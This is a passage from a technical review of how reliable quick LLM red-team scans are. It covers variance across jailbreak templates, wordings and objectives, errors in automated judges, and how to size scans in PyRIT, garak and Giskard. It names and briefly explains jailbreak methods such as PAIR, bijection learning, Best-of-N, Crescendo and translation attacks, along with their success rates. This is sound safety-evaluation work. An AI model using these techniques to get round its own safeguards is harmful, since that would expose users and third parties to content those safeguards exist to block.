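Suppose five of 67 templates are strong, and a team runs a scan with one randomly chosen template every day for 30 days. With a fixed seed, the scan uses the same template each time, so the chance of missing the weakness all month is 92.5%, the same as for a single scan. If the scan draws a new template each day, the chance falls to 10%.

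*EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes between running the same template again, which tests whether the computation is repeatable, and changing the wording or settings, which tests whether the measurement is robust. A fixed seed helps only with repeatability.

Whether a sample is representative depends on the collection it came from and on how the scanner drew it. Timm and colleagues had an experienced red-teamer build another 500 jailbreaks from the same building blocks. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. A scanner with a fixed seed could get repeatable results from either pool, but the results could differ between the pools by a factor of 12 or more. Likewise, no choice of seed can make up for a list of objectives that leaves out the harms the tester cares about.

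Even with a fixed seed, a developer can select a favorable result. If they try ten seeds and publish the scan with the fewest failures, anyone can reproduce the reported failure rate, but it is still too low.

### Experiments on wording

Concern about relying on one wording began with capability tests. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' performance varies widely between prompt formats with the same meaning, and Mizrahi and colleagues argued the same year for testing many wordings and reporting the distribution of scores. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that the sensitivity persisted in larger models and after training to follow instructions. These findings don't by themselves show that safety scores behave the same way, but *EvalSafetyGap* treats them as a reason to test whether they do.

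Two studies have since tested it on harmful requests. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), Machado, Macedo and colleagues at IBM sent the 520 AdvBench prompts to seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They varied whether each prompt included an instruction to be harmless, a request to begin the answer with "Sure", and an attack such as Base64 encoding. Even small changes to the prompt could cause a statistically significant shift in the ASR. Such a shift isn't necessarily large, however, and adding an attack changes much more than the wording. The team also reviewed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to examine the ASR more closely.

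Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five ways: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They gave the same texts to five models, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from the replies.

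Rewording the requests had little effect on the share of unsafe replies, which averaged between 8% and 13% across the five models for every wording. Most of the few significant changes made the models safer. Results for individual requests varied much more. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests drew a safe reply in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 14.9% of requests in the original English and to 27.8% in at least one of the five wordings.

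More attempts produce more successes by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to two of the models. The judge's verdict didn't change for any of the 370 requests, which means that the new failures on those models came from the wording. Different requests were vulnerable to different wordings, and no single wording stood out as the most dangerous. In the variance formula, σ²_T was therefore small and the interaction σ²_OT was large. A scan that uses only one wording may get the average about right but still miss many of the requests that the target would answer if they were worded differently.

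The five wordings are a narrow sample. Three of the four rewordings used the same machine translation to and from Chinese, and none was a jailbreak template, so the differences between templates in a scanner could be much larger.

### Experiments on templates

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measures how much success rates vary within two families of jailbreaks, using 100 objectives from HarmBench. In one family, PAIR, an attacking model rewrites its prompt over several rounds, following one of three published templates. After three rounds against Mistral-7B, an open model, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the objectives. For 88% of the objectives, at least one template succeeded.

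The spread was far wider in bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a made-up code through examples and then asks the harmful question in that code. The team tried 36 versions that varied how much the code changed the text and how many examples they gave. Against Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 81% of objectives, the average was 16% and the worst was 0%, but every objective was achieved by at least one version. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeded on only 17% of objectives, but 43% were achieved by at least one version.

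Maple and colleagues argue that papers should report the whole distribution, since the best version's result overstates what a typical version achieves and understates how many objectives are vulnerable. The argument about typical performance is convincing. The combined figures are harder to interpret, because an objective tested with 36 versions also gets 36 tries, and the experiment doesn't include the control that Zhou and colleagues used. Sending the best version repeatedly might have produced some of the extra successes.

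These results allow a rough check on the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier. If attempts at the same objective are strongly correlated, trying more wordings succeeds on few additional objectives. Fitting a beta-binomial model to the average success rate and the share of requests where at least one attempt succeeded gives a correlation of about 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini in the wording experiment. The correlation is only about 0.02 for PAIR's three templates after one round against Mistral-7B, where at least one template worked on 48% of objectives, compared with the 49% expected from independent attempts.

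If those values applied to PyRIT's 80 attempts, the effective sample size would be about 6 with a correlation of 0.6 and about 58 with a correlation of 0.02. The 0.02 correlation comes from an attack that writes a new prompt for each objective, while PyRIT's default techniques mostly make fixed changes to the same text. An effective sample size of 12 is plausible for such a scan, but the true size depends on the target and the techniques.

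Results vary even more between attack methods. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models with the same prompts and judge. On GPT-5.1, the attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. A tester who used only one attack could have reported almost any level of robustness, depending on which one they picked.

The tester also could not have solved this by choosing an attack that had worked well on another model. Attacks that present the request as code or a formal specification succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model. The tester therefore has to measure the spread between templates on the target itself.

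### Experiments on the choice of objectives

The results from PAIR also show how much the ASR can vary when a scan draws only a few objectives. PAIR's best template worked on 69 of the 100 objectives for Mistral-7B. A scan that drew four of the 100 at random and got the same outcomes would report an ASR of 100% in 22% of runs, 75% in 41%, and 50% or less in 37%. This variation comes entirely from the choice of objectives, since the template and the reply to each objective stay the same.

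Drawing more objectives from the same list reduces this variation, but the result still depends on which list is used. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all derive from the usage policies of major AI companies. They gave each benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and scored the replies with every benchmark's scoring method. When they changed only the prompts, the measured rate of unsafe replies typically varied with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. Changing the scoring method had a larger effect, 15.5 points, though they call that comparison suggestive because they tested only 13 models.

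The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whichever prompts and scoring method the study used. Those in the middle moved much more, and one model adapted for finance moved nine places out of 13. A developer choosing between two models of middling safety could easily find that two respectable benchmarks rank them in opposite orders.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar problem in an analysis of five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four kinds of surrounding software. About 59% of the random variance came from the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that how well a model did relative to the others depended on the benchmark. The reliability of a combined safety score could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. With so few models and benchmarks, the data couldn't show whether the combined score was useful for deciding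 which model to deploy.

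## Experiments that repeat attacks or change the judge

Two runs of the same scan can report different attack success rates (ASRs) even with the same objectives and templates. The target may answer a prompt differently the second time, and the judge may label the same answer differently. Repetition raised the ASR in one experiment and lowered it in another, mostly because the experiments counted successes differently.

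### One reply or twenty

How much a model's replies vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero, the model picks the word it gives the highest probability. Higher settings make it pick less likely words more often.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any jailbreak, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got replies with different labels.

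For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often fewer replies would give a request's usual label, meaning the most common of its 20 labels. A single reply matched the usual label 92.5% of the time, three replies 95.1% and ten replies 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single reply matched the most common of five labels 98.7% of the time at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at one. New replies would probably match a little less often, because Larsen drew the test replies from the same set that determined the usual label.

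The error in the ASR is smaller than the 7.5% error rate for single requests. One reply makes some requests look safer than they usually are and others less safe, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

Larsen recommends at least three replies per request. Three are usually enough to find the most common label, but safety testers often care about rarer ones. If a target complies with a request in 10% of its replies, three replies will include a compliant one only 27% of the time, and a majority vote over 20 replies will almost always record a refusal. In Larsen's data, 454 combinations of request and model produced full compliance at least once. An attacker would need two tries on average for the median combination, but more than five for nearly a third of the 454.

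Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received its most common label. Unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects, and made up 89% of 112 copyright requests but none of 15 self-harm requests. A quick scan that draws copyright requests will therefore vary more between runs than one that doesn't. Using fewer labels reduced the average share of requests with mixed labels, from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance was merged with full compliance, and to 11.4% when it was merged with refusal.

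A temperature of zero doesn't make replies fully repeatable, probably because graphics processors don't always round numbers the same way. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. *The Great Pretender*, a paper from Qualcomm (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), reports a similar difference between commercial models. Across 20 harmless prompts, each sent ten times at temperature zero, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Different wording usually doesn't change the label, however. At temperature zero, only 5% of requests to Llama and 9% of those to Qwen 2.5 had mixed labels.

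Scores on a whole benchmark also vary between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark five times on the same models. The scores differed enough that a researcher's conclusion might depend on chance. They generally varied more after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples.

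The team also fine-tuned two small models five times each on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. If all five versions had the same true rate, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about five points at most. Some of the nine-point gap is therefore probably a real difference in safety, although it was the widest gap among many comparisons and chance may have enlarged it. A developer who fine-tunes a model again, even on the same data, can't assume that the last scan still applies.

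Some of the spread may also come from the judge. In the follow-up paper *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent replies to safety prompts, and that automated judges label these replies unreliably. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

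### Any success, every success or the average

Suppose that prompt i has the same chance p_i of success every time, and that the scanner collects k independent replies to each prompt. A tester can combine the results in three ways:

average = mean of p_i

any-success = mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

all-success = mean of p_i^k

Any-success scoring counts a prompt if at least one reply succeeds, and all-success scoring counts it only if every reply does. In the invented scan of 20 prompts, the average success rate is 15%, the all-success rate is 10%, and the any-success rate is 20%.

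The gap widens with more replies. The next table is based on 20 hypothetical prompts. Two succeed 90% of the time, two half the time, ten 2% of the time and six never.

| Replies per prompt | Average | Any success | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% | 11% |
| 10 | 15% | 29% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 15% | 63% | Under 0.001% |

The target is equally safe in every row. Extra replies make the measured average more precise without changing its expected value, but most of the uncertainty remains when there are few objectives.

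Any-success scoring is appropriate when an attacker can keep retrying. A developer who wants to know how often a single request would succeed can use the average. All-success scoring measures how reliably an attack works, so it can help to rank attacks. It is a poor measure of safety, though, because a harmful reply does damage even if the next attempt fails.

The current version of garak reports both an average and an any-success rate. An example in garak's *Reporting* describes prompts that each succeed in one reply out of five, for an ordinary ASR of 20% and a "hit@5" of 100%. The documentation says that garak follows a method from research on code generation to estimate the rate for fewer tries. With c successes in n replies to a prompt, the standard formula is

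hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

One success in five replies gives a hit@2 of 1 − 6/10, or 40%. By default, garak reports hit@1 and hit@n, where n is the number of replies it collected per prompt. A user who compares the second figure between a scan with three replies per prompt and one with five is therefore comparing hit@3 with hit@5, which are different measures.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the any-success effect without a jailbreak by sending 50 AdvBench requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges they used. With 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software, the ASR was 100% under a keyword judge, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model. One researcher who read the replies informally put it at about 42%.

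Zero successes in 50 single replies is compatible with a 50% success rate after 100 replies per request. If every reply had a 0.7% chance of success, half the requests would succeed at least once in 100 replies, and there would be a 71% chance that 50 single replies all failed. But if a judge scored all 100 replies to each request and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, it would also report about 50%, even if no reply was harmful. The researcher's informal reading, which used no formal criteria, suggests that most of the successes counted by the language model were real.

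Monteuuis and colleagues instead required several harmful verdicts in a row before counting an attack as successful. They tested four attacks, five open models and two judges in 11 combinations. Raising the requirement from one harmful verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in every combination. For PAIR, the attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, it fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that ASRs from a single verdict are too high by that amount.

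The fall in ASR doesn't establish this. Requiring more verdicts can only lower the ASR, because any result with ten harmful verdicts in a row also had a harmful first verdict. At a judge temperature of zero, the ASR was the same for one verdict and for ten, so the fall came entirely from inconsistent verdicts and not from less effective jailbreaks. If a judge correctly flags a harmful reply 95% of the time, independently each time, it will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, and the ten-verdict rule would miss the other 40% of such replies. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the inconsistency but doesn't make the judge more accurate, because it can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

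The size of the fall is also uncertain. The main text describes an evaluation set of 10 prompts, so one changed verdict moves the ASR for that random seed by 10 points. Five seeds give 50 results, and the Wilson interval around 80% runs from 67% to 89%, even before allowing for the repeated use of the same prompts. An appendix on confidence intervals gives the number of prompts as 1,000, which would mean 5,000 results. But the success rates in the main text (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 results better.

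The last two of those rates are for Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. Its ten-verdict ASR was 86% when the judge's temperature was zero and 32% when it was one. Two testers using the same attack, target and judge model could therefore report rates this far apart, and readers would not know why if neither report gave the judge's temperature.

### Different judges, same replies

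In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when garak uses a different judge. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models in 25 of garak's attack categories. Garak's own judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, labelled every reply, and so did Grok 4.1, a language model with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The two sets of labels differed for more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and for more than half of replies in six.

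The team then had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories. Its labels matched those of garak's judges 72% of the time and Grok's 89% of the time. In the malware category, they matched garak's judge 21% of the time and Grok 95% of the time. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did in four categories, including one that tests whether the target repeats text from its training data.

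GPT-5.2, the standard in this comparison, is also a language model with general instructions, so tendencies it shares with Grok could account for part of Grok's lead. They probably don't explain the whole gap, because the first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 flagged ten replies that the author considered failed attacks and missed four that the author considered successful.

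Some of the disagreement between judges is about what counts as a successful attack. In a category called "misleading", garak's judge gave the same label as GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time, so the two were probably applying nearly opposite definitions.

Erez and colleagues write that ASRs can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They calculate this margin from the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it is the most that the two judges' ASRs could differ. The ASRs would differ by that much only if the same judge flagged the reply in every disagreement. If Grok alone flagged ten replies out of 100 and GPT-5.2 alone flagged another ten, the margin would be 20 points but the two ASRs would be equal. The margin also leaves out the sampling error of a small scan.

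Better judges needn't cost much. Replacing all of garak's judges with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the few judges with the most room for improvement raised agreement with GPT-5.2 from 72% to 82% for 15 cents.

Two judges can agree on most replies and still produce very different ASRs. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 replies, but about nine in ten of those matches were refusals. The table shows the ASR each judge's labels would give.

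| Definition of success | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0% | 19.6% |

The same replies can therefore produce four different attack success rates, between 5.6% and 19.6%. At least one of the two judges found full compliance in 3,453 replies, but both found it in only 41% of those.

A judge may also label identical replies differently. When Larsen compared pairs of replies that matched word for word, Claude's labels differed for 0.4% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of pairs from Qwen 2.5. Larsen had left Claude at its default temperature of one, which probably contributed to the differences.

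Judges differ most when a target neither refuses nor helps. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, then translated the replies back into English. A keyword judge, which counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack an attack success rate of 96%, the highest of eight attacks. A language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one target and found that 31 were only the request translated back into English.

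PyRIT's judges can make related mistakes. An example in Microsoft's documentation builds a judge by reversing a refusal check, so any reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, reports that Microsoft's red team saw PyRIT's language-model judges sometimes flag off-topic replies, or harmless replies that merely sounded dangerous, and sometimes miss harmful content behind disclaimers and polite wording. The team has since collected several hundred human-labeled replies to measure such errors.

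In a multi-turn attack, PyRIT ends the conversation as soon as the judge marks the objective as achieved. If the judge is wrong, the scan records a false success and doesn't test whether the next message would have worked. Relabelling the saved conversation later can remove the false success but can't supply the missing replies.

### Accuracy on the replies that matter

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and had people label 6,642 of the replies. They then tested four published judges on a selection of replies, half of which people had rated harmful and half harmless. The judges were right only slightly more than half the time. For replies to undisguised requests, one judge scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on a larger Gemma model.

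People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the collection leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to label. These figures therefore don't mean that a scanner's labels are wrong half the time. Suppose a scan collects 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals. A judge that labels 99% of the refusals correctly, but only half of the other 100 replies, has an overall accuracy of 94%. A judge can thus have an accuracy near 90%, like those reported for Grok and for PyRIT's judge, and still label the replies that determine the ASR almost at random.

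People rated 1,437 of the first judge's 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, so 22% of its flags were right. (The study prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the other way round, but it also reports that replies became rarer towards the harmful end of the rating scale, which fits 22%.) If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being right, five flags for the same objective would include at least one real success 71% of the time, and ten flags would do so 92% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per objective instead of stopping at the first.

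They also correct ASRs by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 versions, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and has 50 chances per objective would report an ASR of 39.5% even if no reply were harmful.

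Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. When the other three judges had all mislabelled a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. In the garak experiment, a majority vote of three language models agreed with GPT-5.2 in 88.1% of cases, slightly less often than Grok alone did.

### Correcting the rate for judge errors

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't restore successes that the judge missed. Correcting for both requires the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity, the share of real failures that it labels as failures. If the true ASR is p, the expected measured ASR is

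m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Nguyen and colleagues use the same relation to show how a judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Solving it for p gives the correction:

p = (m + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The PyRIT sample report described earlier gives its judge an accuracy of 87.85%, with a standard error of 1.64 points. If Microsoft used the usual formula, that standard error implies about 400 labelled replies. The sample report doesn't include sensitivity or specificity, so the example here assumes 88% for both. The invented scan had a measured ASR of 15%, and the corrected rate is

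p = (0.15 + 0.88 − 1)/(0.88 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.03/0.76 = 3.9%

On these assumptions, more than three-quarters of the six reported successes would be false alarms.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to make this correction. Each judge in the next table would be 88% accurate on a test set in which half the replies are harmful.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured ASR if the true rate is 0% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% | True rate implied by a measured 15% |
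|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 4% | 7.8% | 19.2% | 14.5% |
| 88% | 88% | 12% | 15.8% | 27.2% | 3.9% |
| 96% | 80% | 20% | 23.8% | 35.2% | Below 0% |

When attacks seldom succeed, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because nearly all the replies come from failed attacks, which the judge could wrongly flag as successes. A corrected rate below 0% means either that the assumed specificity is too low for the replies in that scan or that chance produced unusually few false alarms. Microsoft's example code for PyRIT retrieves precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) as well as accuracy, and users can usually calculate the specificity from these three figures.

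A clean scan, in which the judge flags nothing, needs a different adjustment. If a judge wrongly flagged 12% of failed attacks, PyRIT's general-purpose scan of 84 attempts would produce no flags only about twice in 100,000 scans. A clean result therefore suggests that the judge's specificity on those replies is much higher than 88%, probably because most of them are plain refusals. The main concern is then successful attacks that the judge misses. If the judge never raises a false alarm but flags only 80% of successful attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 40 clean attempts rises from 7.2% to 7.2%/0.8, or 9.0%. If it flags only half of them, the bound is 14.4%.

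The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often in the scan as it did on its test set, which is doubtful when the attacks differ. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the trained classifier flagged none of 150 results from a science-fiction template, while the language model flagged 56. For the translation attack, the classifier flagged 94 of 150 and the language model flagged four. If the language model was roughly right, the classifier missed nearly every success of the science-fiction template and raised false alarms on more than half the failures of the translation attack, so no single pair of sensitivity and specificity values could correct both rates.

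A test set should therefore contain the kinds of reply that the scan will produce. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) uses 596 replies from a HarmBench set that covers many attacks and models, and treats the majority of three human labels as correct. It measures precision, recall, and how often a judge stops flagging a harmful reply after someone alters the text.

### More attempts around the wrong number

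Judge error is a bias, so running more attempts doesn't reduce it. The table shows the ordinary Wilson interval when the true ASR is 5%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 88%, and the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Most likely result | 95% interval | Share of scans whose interval contains the true 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 flagged | 0% to 49% | 88% |
| 40 | 6 flagged | 7.1% to 29% | 22% |
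| 400 | 63 flagged | 12% to 20% | Almost none |

The interval from four attempts usually contains the true rate, but only because it is so wide. The scan with 400 attempts looks far more trustworthy, but its interval almost always excludes the true rate.

Testers can apply the correction to the ends of the interval as well as to the ASR. For six flags in 40 attempts, the range of 7.1% to 29% becomes 0% to 22%, with negative values cut off at zero. Dividing by 0.76 magnifies the sampling error, so the corrected range is slightly wider, and it would be wider still without the cut-off.

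This range leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which are also estimates. If a specificity of 88% was measured on 200 harmless replies labeled by people, its standard error is 2.3 points. That alone adds an uncertainty of about 6 points either way to a corrected ASR of 3.9%, and running more attempts would not reduce it. A tester with money left after a few hundred attempts may learn more by paying people to label replies than by sending more prompts.

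Garak already makes part of this adjustment. Its developers test its judges on replies with known labels, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*. For results based on at least 30 replies, garak's default confidence intervals account for the judge's sensitivity and specificity if those figures exist. Without those figures, garak treats every label as correct.

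## What a quick scan is good for and how to design one

Scanner developers have good reasons to keep the first run small, and a small scan works well for some purposes. A tester with a few hundred attempts can also learn far more from them than most default settings allow.

### The case for starting small

Microsoft's first example of a scan that PyRIT users might build is a "VibeCheckScenario", which draws a few random prompts from HarmBench "to quickly assess model behavior". The name makes clear that the scan does not certify safety. Giskard also tells users to start with a small number: "Twenty scenarios is enough to tell you whether the plumbing works".

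The technical setup for a scan often doesn't work. Microsoft's log of one sample PyRIT scan contains a string of "too many requests" errors, which are much less trouble in a scan of a few dozen attempts than in one of 80,000. Some faults are easy to miss. One Giskard scan checks an application's answers against the company's own documents. If the user forgets to supply them, the scan generates no tests and prints a warning, but the result otherwise looks like a clean run. A vague description of the application ("a chatbot") produces generic attacks, which a user will notice after reading a handful of conversations.

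Small scans also catch large failures. If someone has switched off a safety filter and half of all attacks now succeed, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 94% of the time. If the success rate is 14%, 20 independent attempts will all fail only about one time in 20.

A small scan also leaves fewer results for someone to read. Giskard describes its scan as a discovery tool that "points you at the conversations to read". If the judge flags 15% of attempts, a scan of 40 attempts leaves six conversations to read, and a scan of 4,000 leaves 600.

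The last argument for a small default is that people don't use slow tools. According to garak's developers, a default run can take 80,000 or more requests, and sending them one at a time often takes days and sometimes weeks. A team that has to wait that long for its first result may never run the tool again. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many more teams test their systems because the default is small.

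### What 40, 400 and 4,000 attempts cost

According to Giskard's *Scan API*, a run of 20 scenarios takes "a few minutes and a few dollars". If that means $3, each scenario costs 15 cents, which covers a model-written attack, a conversation that may last several turns, and a judge. Fixed prompts are much cheaper. The garak scan in the experiment by Erez and colleagues cost about $20 with a language model as the judge. If it covered one of their three models, or about a third of their 23,000 replies, each attempt cost about a quarter of a cent.

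Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, timed a safety test of three small open models on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Their success rates are multiples of 1/330, so the test evidently had 330 requests. Producing and judging the replies took 572 seconds for a Llama model, 2,025 for a Qwen model and 6,310 for a Gemma model, or between 1.7 and 19 seconds per attempt.

| Attempts | Time on one processor | Cost with fixed prompts | Cost at Giskard's rate |
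|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 to 13 minutes | 10 cents | $6 |
| 400 | 12 minutes to 2 hours | $1 | $60 |
| 4,000 | 2 to 21 hours | $10 | $600 |

These are rough estimates, and a target with long replies or an expensive model could cost many times more. Scans take less time when a remote service can answer many requests at once, and the garak developers recommend sending 32 at a time. At six seconds per attempt, with 32 requests running at once, 4,000 attempts would take about 13 minutes, and 80,000 would take about four hours instead of five and a half days.

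Cost is a good reason to limit adaptive conversations. With fixed prompts, though, going from 40 to 400 costs about a dollar, so cost is a weak reason to stop at four objectives.

### When a pass is taken for robustness

Small defaults are not justified when someone reads a pass as evidence that the target is robust. Giskard's documentation warns against this in several places, including the Giskard concepts page: "A scan that finds nothing does not mean your agent is safe."

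PyRIT's names make the mistake easier. Its general-purpose scan uses four random HarmBench objectives, which is close to Microsoft's guidance for a vibe check, but the scan is called RedTeamAgent. A manager who sees a green tick beside that name has no reason to suspect that the scan tried only four requests.

A team can avoid the problem by acting on any confirmed successful attack from a quick scan and treating a clean result only as a go-ahead for a larger scan.

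### Dividing 400 attempts

The variance formula given earlier shows how to divide a larger number of attempts among objectives, templates and repeats. The next table applies it to 400 attempts, using the four variance components estimated from the invented scan: 0.023 for objectives, 0.025 for templates, 0.044 for their interaction and 0.050 for repeats. The calculation assumes that the scanner draws objectives and templates at random and pairs every objective with every template.

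| Objectives | Templates | Repeats | Standard error of the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 11.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 5.1 points |

The grid of 20 objectives and 20 templates has the smallest error and is close to the best possible grid under these assumptions. The order stays the same if all templates have the same average strength, with standard errors of 9.0, 5.4 and 3.7 points.

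A scanner doesn't have to combine every objective with every template, however. It could send 400 different objectives once each, with a template drawn from a library of 67, so that each template serves about six objectives. The standard error is then

√(0.023/400 + 0.025/67 + 0.044/400 + 0.050/400) = 2.6 points

This is half the error of the 20-by-20 grid for the same number of attempts. When an attack succeeds, the tester needs a few more attempts to find out whether the template or the objective was responsible.

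Repeating prompts is the least useful way to use attempts when estimating an average rate, because a new prompt also gives a new reply. The garak developers set five replies per prompt by default and advise at least two, since a single reply can miss behaviour that appears only occasionally. Repeats are sensible when a probe has run out of prompts. Users can also shorten a run by lowering garak's cap on prompts per probe, which was 256 in version 0.13.1, though the developers warn that this makes the results less accurate. If more prompts are available, cutting replies from five to two saves as much time as cutting 60% of the prompts and usually loses less information.

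### How many clean attempts are enough

A tester who wants to show that the success rate is below a given limit can choose the number of attempts in advance. The table gives the smallest number of attempts that supports the claim for each limit at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts are independent and the judge is accurate.

| Claim about the success rate | Attempts needed with no success | Attempts needed if the plan allows one success |
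|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to pick a column before starting. The attempts must also be strictly independent. Twenty-nine disguises of one request don't meet that condition, but 29 randomly drawn requests, each with a randomly drawn template, come close. If the judge detects only 80% of successful attacks, the 1% limit requires 373 attempts instead of 299.

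Ruling out a high harm rate is easier than showing that a target is one of the better ones. In Kaur's comparison of harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that a target has the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth.

### Each change, each night, each release

A team can use different scans for different occasions. After each code change, it can send the same 20 to 40 saved prompts, so that a new failure probably comes from the change. Giskard lets users save a set of generated tests and replay it without paying to generate the attacks again, and it suggests turning every real vulnerability into a permanent test. Sending each prompt several times helps check whether a repair worked. If an attack succeeded in half of its replies before the repair, and the repair had no effect, the attack would fail in all five new replies only 3% of the time.

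A nightly scan can look for new weaknesses. If it draws 40 objectives each night without repeats, it covers all 400 HarmBench prompts in ten nights. Forty clean attempts put the upper bound at 7.2%, and eight clean nights, or 320 attempts, lower it to 0.93%. A tool in garak can merge the reports from separate runs to pool their results.

The pooled bound describes the current target only if the target, judge and settings stayed the same for all eight nights. If the developer replaced the model after the fourth night, the new model has had only 160 clean attempts, and its bound is 1.9%. A company that relies on another firm's model may not know when the model changed.

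Some scanners repeat the same selection instead. According to 0DIN, which makes another scanner, its scheduled daily or weekly scans reuse the chosen probes so that users can follow the success rate over time. This helps users spot changes but never tests anything outside the selection. A nightly scan could include 20 saved prompts to track the trend and 40 new ones to broaden coverage.

The scanner should also fix the number of attempts for each type of harm, a method called stratified sampling. Giskard divides attempts among types at random, so a small scan can leave a type untested, while PyRIT's rapid response scan already takes up to four objectives from each of its seven datasets. Stratifying guarantees that every type is tested but does less to improve precision. Suppose half the requests are of a type that succeeds 2% of the time and half are of a type that succeeds 28%. Taking 20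 of each instead of 40 at random lowers the standard error only from 5.6 percentage points to 5.3. If testers give one type more than its share of attempts, they have to weight each type's ASR by its real proportion when calculating the overall ASR.

Before a release, the team can afford to run 299 attempts for each type of harm that matters. Ten types would take 2,990 attempts, which would cost about $8 with fixed prompts or $450 at Giskard's rate. Since fixed prompts can miss what an adaptive attacker finds, the team should also run several independent adaptive campaigns. It should also run the same attacks on a model known to be weak.

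### Stopping early

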